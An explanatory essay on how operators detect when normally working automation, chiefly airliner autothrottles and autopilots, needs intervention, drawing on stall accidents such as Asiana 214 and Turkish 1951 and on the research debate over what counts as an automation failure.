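# Detecting when normally working automation needs a person to intervene

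## What a person watching automation has to detect

Many machines that people once controlled by hand now run by themselves for long stretches while a person watches. An autopilot flies most of an airliner's route while two pilots monitor it. In a nuclear power plant, automatic controllers hold pressures and water levels steady while a crew monitors them. Some cars steer and brake by themselves as long as the driver watches the road. People who use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing software, are in much the same position.

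The person responsible for such a system is its *operator*. Much of the operator's work is *monitoring*, which means gathering and interpreting information about the automation to judge whether it is doing what the situation requires. If it is not, the operator has to intervene. An *intervention* is any action that changes what the automation would otherwise do, from correcting one setting to taking over completely.

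Monitoring is a formal duty in airline cockpits. One pilot flies, while the other, the "pilot monitoring", follows the flight path, calls out deviations and "intervenes if necessary", according to US Federal Aviation Administration guidance reproduced in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020). That phrase does not specify what makes intervention necessary. An equipment fault can, but so can automation that is working normally and does the wrong thing for the situation. The same behaviour may be right a minute later.

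In the last seconds before touchdown, for example, an airliner's engines go to idle, their lowest thrust, so that the aircraft settles onto the runway and slows down. If the engines are at idle when the same aircraft is several hundred feet up, with its wheels and flaps out and already flying as slowly as it should, it keeps losing the speed its wings need to carry it. If nobody adds thrust, the aircraft eventually stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from the wings and they lose much of their lift. The engines, levers and thrust gauges look the same in both cases, and every part is working.

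Engines can end up at idle without either pilot having decided that they should stay there. Airliners have an *autothrottle*, which sets engine thrust automatically and has several modes. A *mode* is a setting that determines what the automation controls and by what rule. A *target* is the value the automation is set to reach or hold, such as an airspeed. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000) explains that the autothrottle holds either a given airspeed or a given thrust, and that when it holds thrust, the autopilot holds airspeed by raising or lowering the nose with the elevators, the movable surfaces on the tail.

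When the autothrottle is in a speed mode with a target of 137 knots, it increases thrust if the speed drops below the target. In a mode that holds idle thrust, it is designed not to respond to a drop in speed. If the pilot then switches off the autopilot and flies by hand, no automatic function controls speed any more.

Pilots can easily miss that an autothrottle is dormant. According to Aviation Today's *The Role of Moded Input Devices in Airliner Accidents*, a review of accidents commonly found throttle levers that seemed to be holding airspeed but were in a dormant mode, with nothing on the levers to show it. The crew could sometimes have worked this out from the *mode annunciator*, the part of a cockpit display that names the active modes and the armed ones, which will become active once some condition is met. An *alarm*, a sound or light that comes on when a preset condition holds, would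 not help if the condition were idle thrust alone, because every landing would set it off. A dormant autothrottle contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013.

### Abnormal states and states that need action

An *abnormal state* lies outside the system's specified operation, such as when a part has failed or a reading has gone beyond its limits. *Normal behaviour* is whatever the designers built the automation to do, whether or not it suits the present situation. Either may or may not require the operator to act.

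| | No action needed now | Action needed now |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | Engines at idle in the last seconds before touchdown | Autopilot climbs straight ahead after takeoff, towards a hill, and does not yet respond to the command to turn |
| **Abnormal** | A piece of equipment is out of order, and the rules allow the aircraft to fly without it | A failed autopilot lets the aircraft drift off course on final approach |

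In a questionnaire study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain *automation surprises*, events in which automation does something its operator did not expect. The automation was working properly in all of them. In one event, a pilot takes off from a short runway with high ground beyond it. The pilot sets a heading ten degrees to one side, engages the autopilot just after leaving the ground and presses the button that should turn the aircraft to the new heading. The aircraft keeps climbing straight ahead because the autopilot holds the takeoff track until the aircraft reaches a certain height. The researchers note that in most aircraft no display shows that height and the crew cannot change it. The delay would hardly matter over flat country, but with high ground ahead the pilot may have to turn by hand.

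In another event in the study, an aircraft is climbing to its assigned altitude. Just as the autopilot begins to level off, the controller assigns a new altitude below the aircraft's current one. The pilot enters it, but the autopilot has already switched to altitude capture mode, in which it does not respond to new inputs, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off.

For each of these two events, about half the pilots gave only sound explanations. About 32 percent had no sound explanation for the missing turn, and 42 percent had none for the missed altitude. Neither flight experience nor experience with automation made a reliable difference. A pilot who cannot explain such behaviour has no good way to tell it from a breakdown, though in both events the aircraft needs attention whether or not the automation has broken down.

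Defective equipment is common on normal flights. Airlines work from a minimum equipment list, which states what may be inoperative when an aircraft departs. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) reported on a US review of cockpit automation in which observers recorded a malfunction or an item from that list on slightly more than 30 percent of normal flights. Malfunctions were present in about 15 percent of the accidents in the review and in over half of the major incidents. The Foundation also reported that the observers covered 9,165 flights, while the review included only 26 accidents and 20 major incidents. The count for normal flights also includes defects that the rules permit. These figures suggest that the presence of a malfunction is weak evidence that a flight is in trouble, although malfunctions can still be dangerous.

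In *The Art of Operational Safety Monitoring and Recovery at System Run Time*, Butz distinguishes functional safety from operational safety. Functional safety concerns functions that go wrong because of a failed component, a signal error or a software bug. Operational safety concerns a system that misbehaves even though every function performs as specified, either because its functions conflict in a way nobody foresaw or because its state does not match the conditions around it. Butz considers functional faults easy to predict and detect, usually by automatic means, but operational problems hard to detect while the system is running and nearly impossible to correct automatically. If Butz is right, the problems left for people are mostly those in which every function is working as specified.

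Researchers disagree about whether to call these cases failures. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) reviews three aviation events that do not fit a narrow definition of the term. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, prefers to focus on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it "performs as designed" and a safety event still follows. The label makes little difference to a pilot with a hill ahead, who has to turn the aircraft either way.

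### When an intervention is needed

An operator needs to intervene when the system, if left alone, will cross a safety limit or miss its goal and waiting any longer would leave too little time to prevent this.

A goal can be at risk even when no safety limit is close. Pilots and airlines told Mumaw and colleagues about the "slam dunk", in which an aircraft stays at cruising altitude past the point where its flight computer had planned to start the descent. The autopilot holds the altitude perfectly and the speed stays on target, but every mile makes it harder to get down to the altitude that the flight plan requires at a later waypoint. A strong tailwind makes this worse by carrying the aircraft there sooner. The crew has to ask for an earlier descent or warn the controller that the aircraft will not meet the altitude requirement.

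Surroundings matter just as much, because a command that is correct in one situation can be fatal in another. *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. In its account, sensors in the landing legs briefly signalled touchdown when the legs deployed, and the software responded as designed by shutting down the descent engines. That would have been correct on the ground, but the lander was still 40 metres up, and it hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. No operator could have intervened in time, because a radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars and the fall took seconds. When damage follows the first sign that quickly, the remedy has to be in the design.

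The goal, the phase of work, the surroundings and the time left make up the *context*, which is everything beyond the automation's own state that determines whether its behaviour is suitable. Because the need for intervention depends on context, no list of bad states can capture it. Idle thrust, for example, would be a bad state during the approach but not at touchdown.

Rules that combine conditions, such as idle thrust above a certain height and below a certain speed, catch some cases, but it is hard to know which rules to write. Sherry and Mauro (2015), in *Functional Complexity Failures and Automation Surprises*, analysed nineteen accidents in which mechanically sound airliners slowed down until they stalled. They found no failure that consistently set off the sequence, no consistent effect on the automation and no consistent command from it. No single intervention could have dealt with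 all nineteen.

Pilot training has also moved away from fixed values. Older training defined an "upset" by the values an aircraft had exceeded. The current edition of the *Airplane Upset Recovery Training Aid* (2017), produced by ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, with five aircraft manufacturers, counts any divergence from what the pilots intend. The aim is for pilots to step in as soon as the divergence starts. This definition covers more of the situations that need intervention, but it still misses those where the aircraft does what its pilots intend and the intention is out of date, for instance when the wind has changed and the planned descent no longer works.

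### How much time is left

Sherry and Mauro's nineteen accidents all had the same outcome, a loss of speed. An alert that sounds when airspeed gets low can still fail, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

An aircraft is on approach at 137 knots with its engines at idle, and nothing is controlling its speed. It loses 1.5 knots every second. The lowest safe speed is 100 knots. After a signal the pilot needs 5 seconds to understand it and push the throttle levers forward, and the engines need another 8 seconds to respond. That makes 13 seconds, during which the aircraft loses a further 19.5 knots. The latest useful moment for the signal is therefore at

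100 + 1.5 × (5 + 8) = 119.5 knots.

The aircraft reaches that speed, 119.5 knots, (137 − 119.5) / 1.5 ≈ 11.7 seconds after it begins to slow. Suppose the designers have set a low-speed alert at 114 knots. The alert sounds after 15.3 seconds, which is too late even though the speed is still well above the 100-knot limit. The aircraft reaches 100 knots 9.3 seconds later, and by the time the engines respond it has slowed to 94.5 knots.

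No other fixed setting would be right either, because the latest useful moment depends on the circumstances. The cases below are also invented, and each changes one thing.

| Change to the example | Latest speed for a useful signal | Is an alert at 114 knots in time? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119.5 knots | No |
| Speed falls by only 1 knot a second | 113 knots | Yes, by one second |
| Engines respond in 4 seconds | 113.5 knots | Yes, by a fraction of a second |
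| Pilot is busy with a checklist and needs 10 seconds | 127 knots | No |
| Touchdown is 6 seconds away | No signal needed: the aircraft lands at 128 knots | Does not arise |

The example simplifies by assuming constant deceleration. When the pilot or the autopilot raises the nose to stay on the approach path, drag increases and the speed falls faster, so the latest useful moment to intervene comes earlier. The example also treats thrust as arriving all at once after 8 seconds, but a real engine builds thrust gradually.

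An alert set at 130 knots would cover every case in the table, but it would also sound whenever a gust briefly lowered the speed and the autothrottle was about to restore it. Standards for industrial alarms try to manage this trade-off. When the speed is 130 knots and falling, whether the pilot needs to intervene depends on whether the autothrottle will stop the fall. It will add thrust if it is in a speed mode, but not if it is dormant. The airspeed indicator reads the same in both cases, so a pilot who watches only the airspeed cannot tell them apart until most of the time to respond has gone. Mumaw therefore wants the interface to show the automation's current targets, its limits in reaching them and whether it is approaching an operational boundary, in addition to its state.

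### The operator as fault detector

In much of the research on monitoring, people look for malfunctions rather than for situations in which normally working automation needs them to intervene. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews several decades of these experiments, in which observers passively watch an automated system. The experimenter typically plants a fault and measures whether and how quickly people notice it.

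Studies disagree on whether people detect failures better when they control a task by hand or when they watch automation do it. In a 1977 simulator study by Ephrath and Curry, fifteen professional pilots made landings with different amounts of automation. The only failures they missed were in the part of the control task they were flying by hand. Kessel and Wickens, who had people follow a moving target on a screen, found the opposite over several years of experiments. People who steered by hand noticed failures faster and more accurately than those who watched. In later work by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task manually and less than 40 percent when automation did it. In 1981, Rouse had proposed a way to reconcile such results, suggesting that controlling by hand helps if it supplies cues to the failure and leaves enough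 attention free to use them. Gawron finds this plausible but still calls the research sparse and contradictory.

In a 1968 experiment cited in the review and directly relevant to the idle engines, Vreuls and colleagues gave pilots several kinds of autopilot failure on final approach in a simulator. The pilots missed 5 of 216 failures that made the aircraft drift slowly, and 39 of 216 passive failures, in which the autopilot just stopped controlling. Without a caution light, they took an average of 7.15 seconds to detect a drift and 15.68 seconds to detect a passive failure.

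To the pilot, a dormant autothrottle looks much like a passive failure, because it stops acting and nothing moves to signal this. In the invented example, the pilot has to be pushing the levers within 16.7 seconds of when the aircraft starts to slow. An average delay of 15.68 seconds would use up nearly all of that time. The comparison is rough because the equipment and tasks differ. The real situation may well be worse, since Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected fewer automation failures the more reliable the automation was.

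These experiments don't test whether participants can judge if anything needs doing. The experimenter has decided in advance that participants must find the planted fault, so noticing it counts as a success and reporting trouble in a system that has no fault counts as an error. Yet the pilot with the dormant autothrottle would be right to report trouble, even though the system had no fault.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, also started with the operator as a fault detector, but went further than the experiments did. Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants, described the work left to people once designers have automated everything they can. The operator monitors whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, calls someone more experienced or takes over. This does not work well even when the operator only has to detect faults. Bainbridge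 cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, and someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

The automation can also hide the problem. A working controller counteracts any disturbance, so the reading stays steady while the cause grows. For example, if a leak in a tank slowly grows, the controller keeps opening the inlet valve a little further. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, then falls quickly. Bainbridge calls this camouflage and proposed that the automation also monitor unusual movements of the variables.

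People also need time to prepare before they take over. In plants under manual control, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in suddenly by an alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information. The 5 seconds in the invented example apply to a pilot who already knows what the aircraft is doing.

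Bainbridge also noted that the person monitoring a process has to know the correct values, which in some plants change from minute to minute. If the temperature in a batch process has to follow a set curve, for example, the person has to know the curve. Displays can help by showing the current target or tolerances. But a computer that can work out those values could also do the checking, and people will not watch a display closely if it almost never shows anything wrong.

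Automated decisions are even harder to monitor, because a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster. Nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, so operators can only judge whether its decisions are "acceptable". Bainbridge asked on what basis a person should accept or reject those decisions if designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough. She concluded that the person monitoring the computer "has been given an impossible task".

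That conclusion holds for checking the computer's calculations. It is less convincing for judging whether the result suits the situation, because the operator may know something the automation has no data on. The pilot facing the hill needs to know that there is a hill, that the aircraft is not turning, and how many seconds are left, none of which requires recomputing what the autopilot has done.

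## Accidents in which the automation did what it was designed to do

A dangerous loss of speed is harder for a pilot to notice than a hill ahead, particularly when the aircraft is supposed to be slowing down. In all nineteen stall accidents analysed in *Controlled Flight into Stall (CFIS)* (Sherry and Mauro, 2014), the airliner was slowing towards its minimum safe speed, which is about 1.3 times the speed at which it would stall. An aircraft that stalls at 110 knots, for example, should not fly slower than 143. The airliners reached this minimum and kept slowing, although they had no structural or mechanical faults.

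### Four steps to a stall

No two of these accidents followed the same course, but Sherry and Donnelly (2019), in *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes*, describe a general pattern:

1. Something triggers the sequence, such as a faulty sensor reading or a wrong entry by the crew.
2. The trigger affects the automation, which changes mode, takes on an unsuitable target or disengages.
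3. The automation gives a command that is wrong for the situation, such as idle thrust.
4. The aircraft slows below its minimum safe speed.

The crews could have broken the sequence at any step, and Sherry and Donnelly explain why, at each one, they did not do so in time. Either no signal marked the trigger, or one did but the crew could not tell what would follow from it. The cockpit did not explicitly show the change in the automation, and the wrong command did not stand out. By the time the speed was falling, the aircraft was in a manoeuvre that required it to slow down, so the falling speed looked right.

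The change in the automation is easy to miss partly because pilots can set it in 16 different combinations. They can switch four main functions on and off separately: the autopilot, the autothrottle and two navigation functions, one for the route and one for height and speed. Sherry and Donnelly point out that no single display shows which combination is active. Pilots have to work it out from labels, colours and lit buttons in different places.

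In some of the accidents, the automation was still on but in a mode that does not hold airspeed. In others, a function stopped controlling the aircraft without a signal the crew was likely to notice, which is called a *silent disengagement*. On a few flights, including Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501, automatic low-speed protection was also off. *Design of Cockpit displays to explicitly support flight crew intervention tasks* (Sherry and Mauro, 2014) concluded that cockpit displays did not explicitly show when nothing was controlling speed, and that low-speed alerts come only after the speed is already too low.

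Sherry and Mauro (2015) call the problem underlying these accidents a *functional complexity failure*. The automation is so complex that in rare circumstances it gives an inappropriate command even though no component has failed. Their paper, *Mitigating functional complexity failures*, compares this to events that "start a fire and simultaneously turn off the fire alarm".

The claim that no component failed is hard to reconcile with the first step of the pattern, since a faulty sensor is a failed component. It makes more sense as a claim about what slowed the aircraft, which was the autothrottle cutting thrust, as designed, in response to the sensor's bad reading.

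Sherry and Mauro selected flights that ended in a stall, so their nineteen cases cannot show how often the same modes and disengagements do no harm. A mode that contributed to several of these accidents may also have been active on thousands of uneventful flights.

### The reliability that crews have to supply

Sherry and Mauro also write that automatic functions of this kind are certified to a reliability of 10⁻⁵, but the situations in which these accidents happened require 10⁻⁹, so the crew has to make up the difference by monitoring and intervening. In aircraft certification, such figures normally refer to a flight hour, so 10⁻⁵ is one event in 100,000 hours and 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion.

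A simple calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose that a function goes wrong once in 100,000 flight hours and that the aircraft will stall each time unless the crew intervenes. To keep stalls down to one in a billion hours, the share of these events in which the crew fails to intervene can be no more than

10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴,

or one in 10,000. If only one event in a hundred would lead to a stall, the crew could miss one dangerous event in a hundred.

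In experiments, people miss far more often than one time in 10,000. The pilots in the 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues missed 18 percent of passive autopilot failures. At that rate, there would be 1,800 times as many stalls as the standard allows. Two pilots in a modern cockpit with a stall warning should do better, but they would have to do more than a thousand times better to meet the standard.

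The true gap may be even wider. The 10⁻⁵ figure concerns how often a function fails. It is little help in estimating how often a working function ends up in a mode that does not suit the flight, because nothing has failed when that happens.

### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of runway 28L at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died. The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows when the autothrottle's normal behaviour became dangerous.

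The pilot flying was experienced and was training as a 777 captain. The pilot monitoring was an instructor who was supervising a trainee on a scheduled flight for the first time, and a third pilot sat behind them as an observer. The weather was clear, but the runway's glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down at the right angle, was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. They were helped by four lights beside the runway that turn from white to red as an aircraft sinks below the correct path. According to the NTSB's investigation slides, *Operational Factors*, the trainee had never flown such an approach outside a simulator and was "stressed" about it.

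Air traffic control had asked the crew to maintain 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. At that point they were about 400 feet too high. The pilot flying then set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing. This is a normal precaution, and the aircraft kept descending.

To descend faster, the pilot selected *flight level change*, a mode that takes the aircraft to the target altitude. Bramble, an investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said the pilot thought this would minimise thrust and had apparently forgotten that the target had been set to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier. The aircraft was at about 1,500 feet, so the automation started a climb. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Because the pilot had overridden the levers, the autothrottle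 went into *hold* mode, in which it does not control airspeed. Just over seven seconds passed between the selection of flight level change and idle thrust.

The figures below come from the slides and from the NTSB's report, which Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces at length. The first three heights are above sea level, and the others are above the surface.

| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Autothrottle mode | Situation |
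|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:25:55 | 2,085 | 174 | Speed | Five nautical miles out and about 400 feet too high |
| 11:26:29 | 1,500 | 169 | Thrust | Pilot switches off the autopilot |
| 11:26:38 | 1,300 | 165 | Hold | Levers at idle for five seconds; crew sets a target speed of 137 knots |
| 11:26:55 | 1,000 | 151 | Hold | Still 243 feet too high |
| 11:27:15 | 500 | 137 | Hold | Speed on target, height slightly above the path |
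| 11:27:24 | 331 | 130 | Hold | Slightly below the path |
| 11:27:31 | 219 | 122 | Hold | Far below the path; all four lights red |
| 11:27:39 | 124 | 114 | Hold | A caution alert sounds |
| 11:27:43 | About 90 | 110 | Hold | Pilot monitoring pushes the levers forward |

Until 11:27:15 the aircraft was flying faster than its target of 137 knots. The crew wanted to lose speed and height, and idle thrust helped them do both. An autothrottle in speed mode would probably have kept the thrust low too, so for about 42 seconds the wrong mode produced roughly the right thrust. The mode became dangerous when the speed reached the target, but nothing in the automation changed at that moment.

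When Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was at 500 feet, its airspeed was exactly right, and five seconds later the pilot monitoring correctly said "on glide path sir". But the airspeed and the aircraft's height were both passing through their correct values on the way down. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes two signs of this. The thrust levers were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's procedures required a stable approach by 500 feet, and the NTSB concluded that these signs should have led the crew to *go around*, which means to break off the landing and climb away.

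Instead, the speed fell by another 27 knots in 28 seconds. As the aircraft sank below the path, the pilot flying raised the nose to avoid getting lower, which slowed the aircraft further. The pilot flying later recalled thinking that four red lights would mean failing the flight. The pilot monitoring remembered seeing about 120 knots at roughly 200 feet and wondering whether the autothrottle was working.

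The crew also responded late after detecting the problem. The NTSB found that they became aware of the low speed and low path at about 200 feet but did not start to go around until they were below 100 feet, about eleven seconds later by the recorded times. By then, the aircraft could no longer climb away. The NTSB lists this late response as a separate cause, alongside the badly managed descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control and the inadequate monitoring of airspeed. Bramble told the Flight Safety Foundation that the statement of cause also implies another shortcoming, that nobody in the cockpit detected the pilot's mode error.

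Several things made that error hard to catch. The pilot flying did not call out the selection of flight level change, although the airline's rules required it, and the pilot monitoring was probably busy with the flaps. None of the three pilots recalled seeing the autothrottle modes change on the mode annunciator.

The crew also came close to correcting the error by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal practice on visual approaches of switching off both *flight directors*, which display guidance on where to point the nose, and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. According to the slides, the 777 manuals do not mention this practice. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off for even a moment would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, and it would have held 137 knots, but the crew switched off only one.

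Sherry and Donnelly's reasons fit Asiana 214 fairly well. The pilot who selected flight level change was unclear about its consequences, idle thrust did not stand out, and the aircraft was supposed to be slowing down. It is harder to argue that the cockpit did not show the change in the automation, because the annunciator displayed the hold mode. But a pilot has to know what that mode does to understand that nothing is controlling the speed, and the NTSB found that the pilot flying did not know.

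People disagree about how much of this to blame on the design. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, contributed to the accident. Asiana accepted that its pilots shared the blame but called the aircraft's warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining airspeed "inadequate", according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014). Albright doubts that the crew relied too much on automation. He thinks the pilots could not manage a visual approach in a large aircraft, did not fully understand its automation and were reluctant to speak up.

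Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013) reports that a pilot from the US Federal Aviation Administration was also surprised in 2010, when a Boeing 787 slowed in the same way during a test flight. Safety regulators in the United States and Europe raised concerns. Because the behaviour surprised even a regulator's pilot, better training for airline crews is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

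### Turkish Airlines 1951 and American Airlines 903

Idle thrust also played a part in the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. One of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, was faulty, and its false reading made the autothrottle respond as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autothrottle went into *flare* mode, which reduces thrust to idle for landing. According to *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), the autopilot meanwhile kept the aircraft on its vertical flight path, and this led to a stall.

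The autothrottle cut the thrust, which would have been right in the last seconds before touchdown, while the autopilot held the path as it should when there is enough thrust. With its engines idle, the aircraft could hold a shallow path only by raising its nose and slowing down, so the two functions together used up its speed.

An observer who compared the altimeter reading with the rest of the flight would have known that the aircraft was not landing. Van Paassen and colleagues make a similar point about MCAS, the system on the Boeing 737 MAX that contributed to the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes. MCAS was meant to lower the nose when the aircraft was close to a stall. On those flights a faulty sensor indicated a near-stall from the start, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person watching the sensor's signal would have concluded that the sensor had failed, but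 the pilots' instruments did not show the signal. The software checked only that the reading was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted.

Sherry and Donnelly briefly describe American Airlines flight 903, in which the autothrottle stopped controlling altogether. Air traffic control told the crew to wait in a holding pattern at 16,000 feet because of bad weather ahead. The aircraft slowed, levelled off and turned into the pattern with the autothrottle commanding idle thrust. During the turn the autothrottle disengaged without any action by the crew, leaving the engines at idle. The speed fell well below the safe minimum before the crew noticed. The *stick shaker*, a device that vibrates the control column when a stall is near, alerted them.

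Levelling off made the problem worse. A descending aircraft can keep its speed with its engines at idle because it trades height for speed, but in level flight it needs thrust, and it needs more in a turn. The crew would have expected the speed to fall as the aircraft entered the holding pattern, and the autothrottle to stop the fall.

| Flight | Where a fault lies | What the autothrottle did | Why thrust was needed |
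|---|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | No equipment fault. The pilot misunderstood the modes. | Stayed in hold mode with the engines at idle | Speed had come down to its target and was still falling |
| Turkish 1951 | In the radio altimeter that supplied the autothrottle with data | Went into flare mode and reduced thrust to idle | The aircraft was still well above the ground |
| American 903 | Uncertain. Sherry and Donnelly do not say why the autothrottle disengaged. | Disengaged with the engines at idle | The aircraft had levelled off and was turning |

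The disengagement of American 903's autothrottle was normal behaviour if its designers had made it disengage under the conditions of that turn, and an abnormal state if they had not. The distinction didn't matter to the crew during the turn, because they needed more thrust either way. It matters afterwards, in deciding how to prevent similar accidents. A second altimeter to check the first might have prevented the Turkish crash, but it would not have helped Asiana 214, where every instrument was working correctly.

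### The dispute over "automation failure"

Researchers disagree about what counts as an automation failure because the same outcome can arise with or without a fault. This matters for experiments on how operators cope with failures, since the experimenters have to decide what to stage in the simulator. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* argues that definitions can be too narrow or too broad, and that in either case models of human performance explain less than they seem to.

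Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy of automation failures. In van Paassen and colleagues' summary, an *elementary automation failure* is an isolated failure of a component or function. A *systemic automation failure* arises from the way equipment, logic and functions interact. A *human–automation interaction breakdown* arises between the automation and the people using it, for example because a mode is hidden from them. The taxonomy separately lists human and organisational slips and misconceptions, such as switching a function off by mistake.

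In a later reply to fifteen commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson placed Asiana 214 and Turkish 1951 in the same two categories. They classed the flights as systemic failures, because the automation worked as intended but outside the conditions its designers had planned for, and as interaction breakdowns, because it entered unexpected or hidden modes. These categories cover what the flights have in common, but they leave out the altimeter fault on Turkish 1951 and the pilot's mistake on Asiana 214. The NTSB described that mistake as an "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". Skraaning and Jamieson class inadvertent deactivation as a human slip in discussing Eastern Air Lines 401, so by their own criteria Asiana 214 could also belong in a third category.

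Endsley, who studies how well operators understand their situation, objected that the taxonomy does not show how causes lead to effects. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that a taxonomy is meant to classify, and that a linear account of cause and effect would suit complex systems badly anyway. Endsley also objected that the category of human slips blames operators for problems that come from design or organisation. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that most entries in the category already name causes such as poor usability, inadequate training or fatigue, though they reworded some to avoid misplaced blame.

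Skraaning and Jamieson concede her objection that no evidence shows people perform differently in the different categories. This is the most important objection, because if crews respond the same way to a false altimeter reading and a misunderstood mode, separating the two will not help predict what crews do. It may still help engineers prevent the accidents. Skraaning and Jamieson are running simulator studies of systemic failures with nuclear plant operators to find out whether such failures cause particular difficulties.

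In a passage that Skraaning and Jamieson quote, Mumaw writes that human factors specialists should concentrate on the interface rather than try to define the range of automation failures. Skraaning and Jamieson find this "unnecessarily self-limiting" and too reactive, because it works backwards from accidents to corrections of the display. They would first identify recurring mechanisms and then look for remedies.

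Asiana 214 gives each side some support. A display that clearly showed that nothing was controlling the speed would have addressed the crew's misunderstanding, whatever the type of failure. But better information might not have been enough, because the crew lost about eleven seconds after they knew the aircraft was low and slow. On Turkish 1951, the altimeter and the logic that relied on it needed attention as well as the display.

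Van Paassen and colleagues start from the operator's goals. In their view, automation fails if it prevents operators from achieving the goals they are responsible for, even when every part works. They distinguish four classes:

- A *basic failure* is a breakdown of hardware, including sensors and power supplies.
- A *design-induced failure* occurs when automation works as programmed but defeats the user's purpose, usually because the designers did not foresee the circumstances. When a Boeing 737 MAX lost a door plug and cabin pressure, for instance, the cockpit door opened automatically, as designed, and blocked a lavatory door.
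- A *coordination failure* occurs when people cannot properly see, understand or control what the automation is doing.
- A *systemic failure* comes from several automatic functions interfering with each other or competing for the operator's attention. Van Paassen and colleagues use Turkish 1951 as an example.

The four classes are based on Rasmussen's model of human behaviour, which separates practised skills, the use of rules, and reasoning from knowledge. Skraaning and Jamieson think the comparison works for the first two classes and is strained for the other two, but they call the four classes intuitive. They also agree that a failed sensor counts as an automation failure from the operator's point of view, even if an engineer would not consider the sensor part of the automation.

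By this definition, Asiana 214 looks like a coordination failure. The pilots had mechanical control, since the levers were within reach and would have worked, but they didn't know they needed to use them. Whether the automation "prevented" them from reaching their goal depends on how well one can fairly expect a trained crew to know its modes, and the NTSB and Asiana disagreed about much the same thing.

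Wording can also affect who is held responsible for an accident. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues that the term "automation failure" directs investigators towards the technology and its testing, while "human performance challenges" directs them towards operators and their training. Neither term draws attention to organisations that knew about a problem and did not deal with it. Chiou suggests allowing several labels for one event, so that the people responsible for different parts of a system have to resolve the problem together. That would suit Asiana 214, where the NTSB found shortcomings in the flying, the supervision, the training and the manufacturer's documentation.

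Skraaning and Jamieson accept overlap but worry about making the term "automation failure" too broad. They argue that if it covers every bad outcome involving automation, experimenters can no longer use it to decide what to test.

### What each definition means for experiments and design

Researchers who count only broken parts as automation failures run experiments with planted faults, as Vreuls and colleagues did. Such experiments are somewhat relevant to American 903, where the autothrottle disengaged, but barely relevant to Asiana 214. Designers who use the same narrow definition make parts more reliable and add spare sensors.

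Experiments would need to stage a wider range of events to cover Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy. An experimenter could feed a false height to a working autothrottle and see whether crews recognise that the aircraft has gone into its landing mode too early. In their reply, Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review by Kanaan and Donmez, who classified 93 failure events from 164 studies of driving automation using the taxonomy. Of these events, 82 involved unexpected or hidden modes and 22 involved takeovers that an elementary failure could have caused, with some overlap between the groups. Only two studies used systemic failures. The review partly contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson's earlier suggestion that experimenters rarely stage anything except a sudden, unexplained loss of function, but it supports their complaint about lack of variety.

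Mumaw's approach would keep the automation the same and vary the display. If pilots in a simulated Asiana approach add thrust sooner with one display than with another, that result is useful to designers, whatever they call the event. Van Paassen and colleagues' definition implies a check at an earlier stage, in which designers would go through each rule in the automation and look for circumstances where following it would work against the operator. A rule such as "stay at idle after the pilot has overridden the levers" would fail that check for an aircraft at 500 feet with its speed on target and falling.

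All of these methods can still miss the judgement the Asiana crew had to make. If an experimenter shows pilots only landing approaches in which the autothrottle is dormant and the speed is too low, a pilot who adds thrust every time will get a perfect score. On the real flight, adding thrust at 11:26:38, when the aircraft was 28 knots too fast and hundreds of feet too high, would have made the approach worse. About forty seconds later, adding thrust was essential, although the autothrottle was in the same mode and the levers were in the same position.

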